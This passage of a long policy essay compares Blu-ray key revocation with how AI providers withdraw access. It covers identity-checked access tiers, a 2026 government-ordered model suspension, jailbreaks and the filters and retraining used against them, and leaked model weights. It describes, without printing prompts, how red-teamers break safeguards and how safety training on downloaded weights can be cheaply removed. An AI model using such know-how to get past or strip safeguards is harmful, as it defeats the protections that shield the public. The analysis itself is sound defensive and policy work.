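| List of permitted addresses | Requests from anywhere else | Work by staff or servers whose address changes |
| Hard spending limit | Most charges above the limit | The customer's own requests once the money runs out |

None of these measures stops customers who resell their own access or banned users who come back under another name, because the provider has given them valid credentials.

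### Compared with 87 days

| Case | Time from leak or warning |
|---|---|
| WinDVD key, 2007 | 87 days from publication to the first discs that excluded it |
| OpenAI keys found by GitHub, 2021 | A few seconds from publication to cancellation |
| xAI key, March 2025 | At least 59 days after the first warning |
| xAI key, July 2025 | At least a day after publication |
| Google keys with access to Gemini, 2025 | 21 days from Truffle Security's report to the first blocks |

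These periods start and end at different points. The Google keys had been exposed for some time before Truffle Security reported them, and the xAI figures are minimums because neither outlet gave a revocation date.

AACS LA needed at least several weeks to act. xAI had no players to update or discs to press and could have cancelled its key on the day of the first warning, but it took at least two-thirds as long as AACS LA did.

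An API key stops working for everything once the provider cancels it, but the revoked WinDVD key still opens every disc that came out before 22 May 2007.

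## Can an account or an access tier be withdrawn from the right people only?

Closing an account or cancelling its key stops a credential from working, but the person who used it can open another account.

Blu-ray revocation has a similar limit. AACS LA can exclude one player out of two billion because it issued every key set and a manufacturer paid for each one, but it doesn't know who owns the player. An owner whose player stops opening new discs can buy another, and SlySoft got around revocation by extracting keys from a different player. Returning to a chatbot after a ban may be easier, requiring little more than a new email address.

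A ban's effect therefore depends on how long the person stays out. Suppose a provider takes D days to notice that someone is misusing an account, and the banned person takes T days to get a working replacement. That person has access for D/(D + T) of the time. If detection takes 30 days and a replacement takes one day, the share is 97%. Cutting detection to one day lowers the share to 50%. If detection still takes 30 days but an identity check raises the replacement time to 60 days, the share is 33%.

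To make T longer, a provider has to recognize a banned user who opens a new account. If it checks only an email address, a banned user with a new address looks like a new customer. A passport is harder to replace. Providers have therefore started to check more, especially before they give access to their strongest models or loosen safeguards.

### What OpenAI checks for cybersecurity work

A request for code that exploits a known software flaw may come from an attacker or from an engineer testing a repair. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how the company bases its response on who is asking. In its example, GPT-5.5 refused such a request under ordinary access but wrote the code for a vetted defender. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version in limited preview, would also test the code against a live system. OpenAI's safeguards still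 block some requests from approved users, such as those for help stealing passwords.

OpenAI now runs this programme under the name Daybreak. It has two tiers above ordinary access, and OpenAI lists what each one unlocks:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Adults, organisations and governments | Businesses and other organisations |
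| Models that refuse less | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier main models | Those models, plus GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

As an exception, Blue users in an organisation with Red approval can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models. Paying more doesn't guarantee admission to either tier. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security expertise, the defensive work it plans and the workspace it will use.

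Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small device holding a private key that nobody can copy off it. When a user registers the device, OpenAI checks a signed statement about its model, a form of attestation. It currently rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120. This is a little like how AACS LA can exclude a whole line of players, although here the owner has good reason to keep the secret safe. The device makes it harder for a thief to take over an account, but it doesn't tie every session to one machine, because users also register a second way to sign in.

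Daybreak is off by default, even after OpenAI approves an organisation. The organisation's administrator turns it on for chosen employees or API projects, and the user then has to enable it for the request. The administrator can later remove one employee or project without affecting the others, and the change takes effect within about 15 minutes. But this precision depends on the organisation, because OpenAI approves the company and leaves it to decide which of its staff to trust.

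OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling or sharing their access, or building it into products for outsiders. A customer that broke this rule would recreate the problem of a shared key set, because OpenAI could cut off the customer but might not know who made each request.

### Biology tiers and restricted previews

OpenAI's biology programme is open only to organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to prove its identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe research that fits its institution's mission. The applicant must also have ways for staff to report misconduct, controls against abuse of access by insiders, and a named person who oversees the programme. If it suspects unauthorised access or misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

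The reporting duty gives OpenAI a source of information that AACS LA lacks. A pirate has no reason to report that a player's keys have leaked, but a university or drug company risks losing its own access if it hides a problem. These institutions can still report only the problems they notice.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two further access tiers for a separate family of life sciences models. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research gives access to stronger models, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research, after a further review. OpenAI monitors Research users less strictly than Discovery users, so the extra review partly replaces monitoring. Approving one laboratory doesn't admit the rest of its university, even though everyone there has the same kind of email address.

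In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 as a restricted preview to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on the same day. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only the partners had permission to use it.

### Losing a tier, sometimes by mistake

When OpenAI withdraws Daybreak from an account, the user keeps ordinary ChatGPT and all existing chats, much as a Blu-ray player with expired keys still plays old discs. An individual can lose approval by switching off the required account security, having no qualifying hardware key or moving down to a plan that doesn't qualify. OpenAI sends a notice, and the user can fix the problem and reapply, but may not be readmitted. Support staff can't override or explain the result of an identity check.

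Access can be withdrawn wrongly even from people who have broken no rule. The user who started the forum thread *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* received a withdrawal email on 7 July 2026 giving an ineligible plan as the only reason. The email included instructions to contact support about any error, but support replied that the matter was outside its control.

In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reported losing the Daybreak Blue tier on 19 August, and another reported losing it a day after getting it. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* describes a user losing the tier without warning after more than a month. These are individual complaints, but OpenAI has acknowledged removing Daybreak Blue from some accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised, called the fault "our error", and told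 the people affected to apply again under the current rules. It didn't explain whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification or damaged the records of people who should have passed.

OpenAI also wrongly suspended some users' accounts on 5 June and restored their access that day, according to IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), which copies OpenAI's status notices.

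Even a very accurate system wrongly flags many people when a service has millions of accounts. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and one in 10,000 is abusive. A detector that catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 9,000 abusers and about 100,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then cleared 95% of the innocent people and none of the abusers, the provider would still ban about 5,000 innocent people. AACS LA doesn't have this problem, because it looks for a particular key in a pirate's program and doesn't have to judge anyone's behaviour.

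### The withdrawal of 12 June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, but its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the department.

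| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its order, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 23 June | A company sues over the order |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores both models |

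The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) relays the two sides' conflicting accounts of how much this mattered. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the flaw could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the method had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

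Anthropic later tested weaker models and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. But whichever account is right, the order's target didn't fit the danger well, because an American could have used the same method.

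The legal basis was also uncertain. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. It is less clear that someone who sends a question to a model and gets an answer has received the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading "a considerable stretch", since the user never sees the model's weights or code. It also points out that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible on its face, but noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

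Access returned without a court having to settle the question. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic first described the complete shutdown as the way "to ensure compliance". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Rozenshtein had given the same reason on 15 June, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* also gave it.

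Anthropic had started asking some users for government ID only in April, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), so it had no documents for most users. The documents it did have might not have shown whether a user was a foreign national. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists driving licences among the accepted documents, and a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. A foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder is a foreign national under the export rules, because those rules exclude lawful permanent residents of the United States.

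Business customers posed a harder problem. When a travel company puts a hosted model on its website, Anthropic knows the company but not the visitors who use it. Anthropic could have obeyed the order selectively only if every such customer had checked the nationality of its own users on a Friday evening.

This explains the first night better than it explains the next two and a half weeks. Anthropic could have asked Americans for passports and readmitted them as they passed, since it says a check usually takes under five minutes. The order allowed this, but Anthropic would have had to check a great many people, and it expected the dispute to end soon. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that US citizens were free to use Fable 5 in theory, and joked that he had no choice but to write his newsletter without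 its help. The first customers to return were organisations that Anthropic and the government could approve by name.

Anthropic was in the same position as AACS LA when a key set shared by every copy of a product leaks. It couldn't quickly cut off some users without cutting off all of them. AACS LA waited while honest WinDVD users installed new keys, which left the leaked keys working for 87 days. The Commerce Department didn't wait, so everyone it wanted to exclude lost access, but every permitted user also lost it for more than two weeks. Those users couldn't restore their access by installing a patch and had to wait for the government to change its mind.

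The order affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government, and said officials had asked for the limit. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, argues that after what had happened to Anthropic, such a request was voluntary in name only. The think tank is critical of the administration but accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The government has since completed a framework for new models but hasn't published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic matters that remained unclear in October, such as which models the framework covers, so customers can't tell which models they might lose at short notice.

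### For and against checking identity

The June case is an argument for identity checks, because a provider that knew who its users were could have obeyed the order and kept serving most Americans. In light of the case, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

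Checks also make bans last longer, and they let a provider give more access to people it has vetted. OpenAI argues that it can widen access to strong cyber models only if it is more confident about who is using them, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Without that knowledge, it would have to refuse engineers as well as attackers.

The drawback of identity checks is that people have to hand over sensitive documents. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, which collects a photo of the ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on this data or keep its own copies of the images, and that Persona must delete them within set limits. But Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention, and Anthropic will disclose it if a valid legal process requires it. A leaked face image is also harder to remedy than a leaked API key,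 which can be replaced quickly, because people can't change their faces.

People who have only a photocopy, a temporary paper document or a digital driving licence can't pass Anthropic's identity check, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Even people who pass a check may be refused access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a paying customer named Mike complained that OpenAI still refused him access after Persona had verified his documents in August 2025.

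The most serious complaints concern nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected reports in October from people who lost their Claude accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One said he was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available, and that Anthropic had charged him for a subscription two days earlier. Others wrote from Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy restricts where people may use Claude but doesn't mention citizenship.

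Meduza relied on what the users said, and Anthropic had not commented. Some of the users may have broken other rules, and some people with Chinese passports passed the check although China isn't a supported country either. But if the reports are accurate, Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in June and was excluding some of them by passport in October. A check that lets a provider exclude fewer people in an emergency also gives it new grounds for excluding people at other times.

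Determined abusers can use someone else's identity. A live selfie should stop someone who has only a stolen passport photo, but not someone who pays a friend to pass the check and then uses the friend's account. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview in April partly through a contractor who had genuine access. The group that Microsoft sued used real customers' credentials, and in such a case an identity check identifies the victim instead of the abuser.

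Identity checks may still help when an abuser borrows someone else's identity, because once the provider bans that identity, the abuser has to find another willing person, which is harder than getting a new email address. That benefit seems worth the intrusion for a model that can break into computer networks, but much less so for an ordinary chatbot, where the provider would have to check millions of people who pose no such risk. OpenAI's cyber programme roughly follows this approach. It requires no special check for standard access and reserves the most demanding checks for GPT-6 Cyber.

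### Notice and appeal

AI providers promise the customers they cut off much less than AACS LA promises a manufacturer whose key it wants to expire early:

| Who loses access | Warning | Reasons | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer with an AACS key | Usually at least 15 days | One from a fixed list | An arbitrator |
| Individual with Daybreak Blue | None promised | The notice identifies the requirement, if it concerns security or the plan | OpenAI, through a new application |
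| Organisation in OpenAI's biology programme | None promised | None promised | OpenAI, at its "sole discretion" |
| Claude user | None promised | Sometimes only a general reference to the rules | Anthropic's own safety staff |

The biology terms allow OpenAI to suspend or end access without a refund, and to add new conditions for keeping it. Anthropic's grounds for banning an account include repeated breaches of its usage policy, opening the account from an unsupported location and being under 18. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form. One user in Georgia shared a letter that referred to "a large number of signals" of policy violations, which Anthropic's staff had reviewed, but it didn't name any of the violations, which makes it hard to appeal. Another user, whose post on X Meduza cited, had appealed without success and could only export his old chats.

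The comparison makes AACS look slightly better than it is, because its protections cover only the manufacturers that sign its licence. A viewer whose copy of WinDVD stopped playing new films in 2007 had no arbitrator to go to.

An AI provider also has a good reason not to copy the notice period. Fifteen days' warning would give someone using a model to attack a hospital fifteen more days to do it. The provider could give reasons and offer an independent review after closing the account, when they would no longer help the attacker much, although very detailed reasons might teach abusers how the provider detects them. Advance notice carries no such danger when someone has merely changed plans or lost a hardware key, so the provider could give it in those cases.

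In June, Anthropic asked the government for something similar. It accepted that officials should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would add public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic's users could reasonably ask the company for the same things.

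## Is a jailbreak something that can be revoked?

A customer who has a valid API key and has passed every identity check can still type in a jailbreak, which is text that gets past the safeguards. The provider can cancel the key because it issued it, but it didn't issue the jailbreak, and anyone who reads that text can try it from their own account.

### A flaw in the design

The closest Blu-ray equivalent to a jailbreak is the weakness that let attackers extract WinDVD's keys in 2007. AACS LA could revoke the keys, but the weakness remained until InterVideo restructured its program. Fixing a jailbreak is like that restructuring.

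Specifying exactly what to block is also harder for an AI provider than for AACS LA. Changing one digit of a player key produces a different key, which AACS LA has no need to revoke, but a jailbreak may still work after someone rewords it. The provider therefore has to block a family of texts, including some nobody has written yet, without blocking the harmless requests that resemble them.

A jailbreak can lower the quality of a model's answers, whereas a leaked Blu-ray key gives access to the film at full quality. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions with and without two jailbreaks. The score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find a jailbreak that harms the answers less.

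Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only behaviour that the safeguards block as a precaution, narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. It rated the Amazon researchers' method, which led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026, as minor. The Commerce Department evidently took the report more seriously, and it and Anthropic had no common scale.

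Anthropic and several other companies have since drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Each jailbreak gets a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise for reasons such as a repair being unlikely soon. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious in December 2021, but it scores zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall to zero without any repair, once other tools can do the same thing.

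*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would respond to misuse. Developers can train the model to refuse, monitor requests with automated filters, or restrict users who often trigger those filters. They could also try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, which would come closest to revocation because no wording could bring that knowledge back. According to the paper, nobody had yet found a way to do this well, and it might damage useful abilities too.

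### Blocking the pattern with a filter

A filter, or classifier, is a smaller AI system that checks the main model's inputs, outputs, or both. The provider can update it without changing the main model.

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore tested how well a provider could do by fixing weaknesses quickly instead of trying to resist every attack. They gave the defence one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each kind, and the researchers retrained a filter on these and on harmless requests.

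After the filter was retrained, new attempts of the same six kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. The success rate of altered versions that the filter hadn't been trained on fell by a factor of more than 15. Without the imitations, the retrained filter let through about 12% of attacks on average, compared with 1.3% with the full set. A cheaper method, in which a language model wrote fixed text patterns to block, worked well against the same kinds of attack, but its effectiveness dropped more against altered versions than the filter's did.

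These results are for models from 2024, and the researchers chose the altered versions in advance. A real attacker would see that a jailbreak had stopped working and adapt. The experiment also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues warned that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can cause great harm, because someone has to get that answer before the repair can begin.

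Anthropic's researchers tried to stop the first successful jailbreak as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A language model used the list to generate training examples, which other software translated and rephrased. The researchers trained two filters on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the filters.

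Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

That early version refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. In the researchers' tests, a later version blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000 hours apply to the early version, not the one with the 0.38-point increase.

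Cunningham and colleagues then built a successor that uses less compute. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter, which reads the question and answer together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger filter's.

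Testers tried to get four AI systems to answer eight forbidden questions. A flaw counted as high-risk if it yielded answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
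| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers attacked the last system for about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. It has the lowest rate of flaws per attempt, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, they would have found one or none by luck about 12% of the time at that rate, and about 48% of the time at the third system's rate. So the last system is probably stronger than the first, but this evidence doesn't show whether it is stronger than the third.

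That matters because experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, although their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. The clearest gain from the new design is that it takes less compute, so a provider can now check every request.

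### Retraining the model

A provider can also train the main model to recognise jailbreaks and refuse. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models whose cyber abilities it rates as critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If every attempt were independent, a model that refuses 91.5% of the time would withstand ten attempts 41% of the time, and one that refuses 59% of the time would do so 0.5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a test with automated attackers that adjust to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attempts allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

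The system card gives some evidence that the training covers variants. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, and Astra still refused most of them. But OpenAI had its attackers write these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains the older models' low scores. If the cyber figures come from similar prompts, they exaggerate the improvement. The system card's tests also leave out OpenAI's filters, so they don't measure how hard the finished product is to jailbreak.

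Retraining is usually slower than changing a filter, because the developer has to check that the new model still does everything else well. There were 69 days between GPT-5.6 going to its first outside users on 26 June 2026 and Astra coming out on 3 September. New training can also accidentally undo an earlier repair and let an old jailbreak work again, whereas a revoked player key stays revoked on every later disc. OpenAI therefore retests each new model against the jailbreaks it already knows.

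Filters and a model's own refusals work best together. In a June dispute over a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, reported by SecurityWeek, Anthropic said its filters are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch off the filters.

### Acting against the account

Closing an account takes effect almost at once, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else. A provider can also restrict an account without closing it. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so someone flagged by mistake gets a more cautious model instead of a ban.

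Closing accounts is most useful while people are still looking for a jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues' testers made about 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk flaw. If a provider closed each account after 100 such attempts, an outsider would need nearly 2,000 accounts to make as many. Closing accounts doesn't help once someone has posted a working jailbreak online, because the next person may need only one attempt.

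| Response | How soon it can start | Does it cover variants? | Who is wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or broader filter | Days to weeks, or sooner in an emergency | Many, if the training examples are varied | Anyone whose harmless request looks similar |
| Retrained model | Usually weeks to months | Many, but old flaws can return | Anyone, if the model becomes too cautious |
| Action against the account | Minutes, once the provider notices | All of them, but only from that account | The account holder, if the provider is mistaken |

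### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government summarises this by saying that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. UK AISI also found weaknesses in every system it tested.

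The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies on how testers look for such weaknesses, reports that some providers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Jailbreaks for some kinds of request take only about ten minutes, because companies have focused their defenses on a few dangerous subjects. A model can therefore resist questions about weapons for hours but produce offensive text within minutes.

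Ordinary users would probably need longer than these experts. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its misuse monitors. It also switched off some enforcement during the tests. But far more people try to break a popular model than work on any testing team.

Anthropic reports that outside firms tested Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that jailbreaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

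The conclusion is reasonable, but Trajectory Labs tested for only 74 hours. One system in Cunningham and colleagues' study had a universal jailbreak that took 100 hours to find, which a 74-hour test could easily have missed.

### What harmless users lose

A service that handles 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them at a refusal rate of 0.05%, and 380,000 at 0.38%. Some of those refusals are correct, and the rest mainly affect people whose work resembles an attack, such as security engineers and biologists.

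Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistakes by setting its filters to block requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the filter that Anthropic added after the Amazon report blocked ordinary coding or debugging, users could see the block, and their request went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so they got a weaker answer instead of none.

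Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, then apologised and made the restriction visible. Hidden limits may slow an attacker down, but an honest user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is bad at the task or has been restricted.

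Biologists had to wait longest for a narrower filter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with almost every biology question blocked, including many about everyday health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced the narrower filter on 7 August, 59 days later. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the list of permitted topics with outside experts, then retraining and testing the filter. The new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, though professional work in areas such as virology still went there.

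A provider can quickly build a filter that blocks too much, but needs much longer to build one that blocks only what it should. Unlike AACS LA in the WinDVD case, Anthropic blocked first and let people back in later. That order makes more sense when the possible harm is a biological weapon than when it is a copied film, but it makes people who have done nothing wrong wait to regain access.

The trade-off can improve over time. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cyber filters wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but still more than Claude Opus 5's. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

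### When a repair reaches everyone at once

When a provider that hosts a model installs a new filter, the filter applies to every user's next request. Unlike a revoked Blu-ray key, which still decrypts older discs, a blocked jailbreak stops working on all of the provider's models, as long as the provider also repairs the older ones. The filter can't affect answers that people have already received.

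The repair still takes time. In the Fable 5 case, 18 days passed between the government's order and Anthropic's announcement of the new filter. That time may not all have gone into the repair, because *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes a political dispute as well as an engineering problem. Anthropic now promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and has a team watching for reports around the clock. OpenAI has a similar programme. Neither company's announcement sets a deadline for finishing a repair.

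Suppose an expert starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as the provider repairs the last one. If the search takes S hours and the next repair takes R hours, the model is free of working jailbreaks for a fraction S/(S + R) of the time, which has the same form as Felten's C/(C + L).

| Time to find the next jailbreak | Repair takes 1 hour | Repair takes 1 day | Repair takes 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
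| 10 minutes | 14% | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| 6 hours 40 minutes (40 times as long) | 87% | 22% | 1.5% |
| 100 hours | 99% | 81% | 19% |

A 40-fold improvement like the one UK AISI measured therefore helps a provider that can make repairs within an hour much more than one that needs weeks. The figures hold only if the provider learns of each jailbreak immediately. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private, as SlySoft did with its spare player key, delays the start of the repair. A provider can search its records for signs of a private jailbreak, which AACS LA could never do with players in people's homes, but it has to be able to recognise them.

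None of this helps with a model that runs on the user's own hardware. Anyone can download two of the three models that Peng and colleagues protected, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The retrained filter works only if the person running the model installs it, and someone who wants forbidden answers can leave it out.

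## Can model weights be revoked once they have been copied?

A copied weights file is like a decrypted film. It needs no key or account, and it keeps working even if the company that made it goes out of business.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) treats published and stolen weights as one problem, because in both cases the developer can no longer shut the model down. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls the release of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, one-directional, because the developer can't close the model again afterwards, whereas a closed model can be opened at any time. Z.AI, a Chinese company and one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open models itself, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

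A developer can still publish a repaired version, but as Tse and colleagues point out, nobody has to install it. AACS LA could count on most owners updating their players because they wanted to watch new films. Someone who uses a model to write malware has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses, unless the new version is also much more capable.

Safeguards inside the file don't last long either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments in which researchers removed them. One team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model from 2023, for less than $200 of computing. Another needed only about a hundred training examples to undo a model's safety training. Researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through a service that let customers retrain it, but in that case the provider can delete the altered version.

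The harm from a stolen model shrinks a little over time, as other models surpass it and its capabilities become easier to get elsewhere. But the stolen model can still do everything it could on the day of the theft.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several torrents, which let people who download a file also supply it to others.

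The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which is much more than a 128-bit Blu-ray player key but little enough for a hobbyist to download and store.

Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March 2023, 17 days after its LLaMA weights leaked (Meta, 2023). It alleged that all or most copies of the reported project infringed its rights to the same extent as the original, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. This made the material harder to find on GitHub, but it couldn't affect the torrents or the copies people had already downloaded. It was also unclear whether copyright protects weights at all, because a training program produces them automatically.

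In June two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive that its vetting seemed to have been minimal. They wrote that the full model had appeared online within days and was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A month later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download under a licence.

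The result was much like that of AACS LA's 2007 legal letters about the leaked processing key. Meta's position was worse in one respect, because AACS LA could still stop the published key from working on new discs, whereas running the leaked model required nothing further from Meta.

### Leaks and thefts since then

In January 2024 a compressed version of a model by Mistral, a French AI company, appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old model, said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked it, and suggested that the poster might credit Mistral. The watermark Mistral had put in the copy could help show where it came from but couldn't stop it from running.

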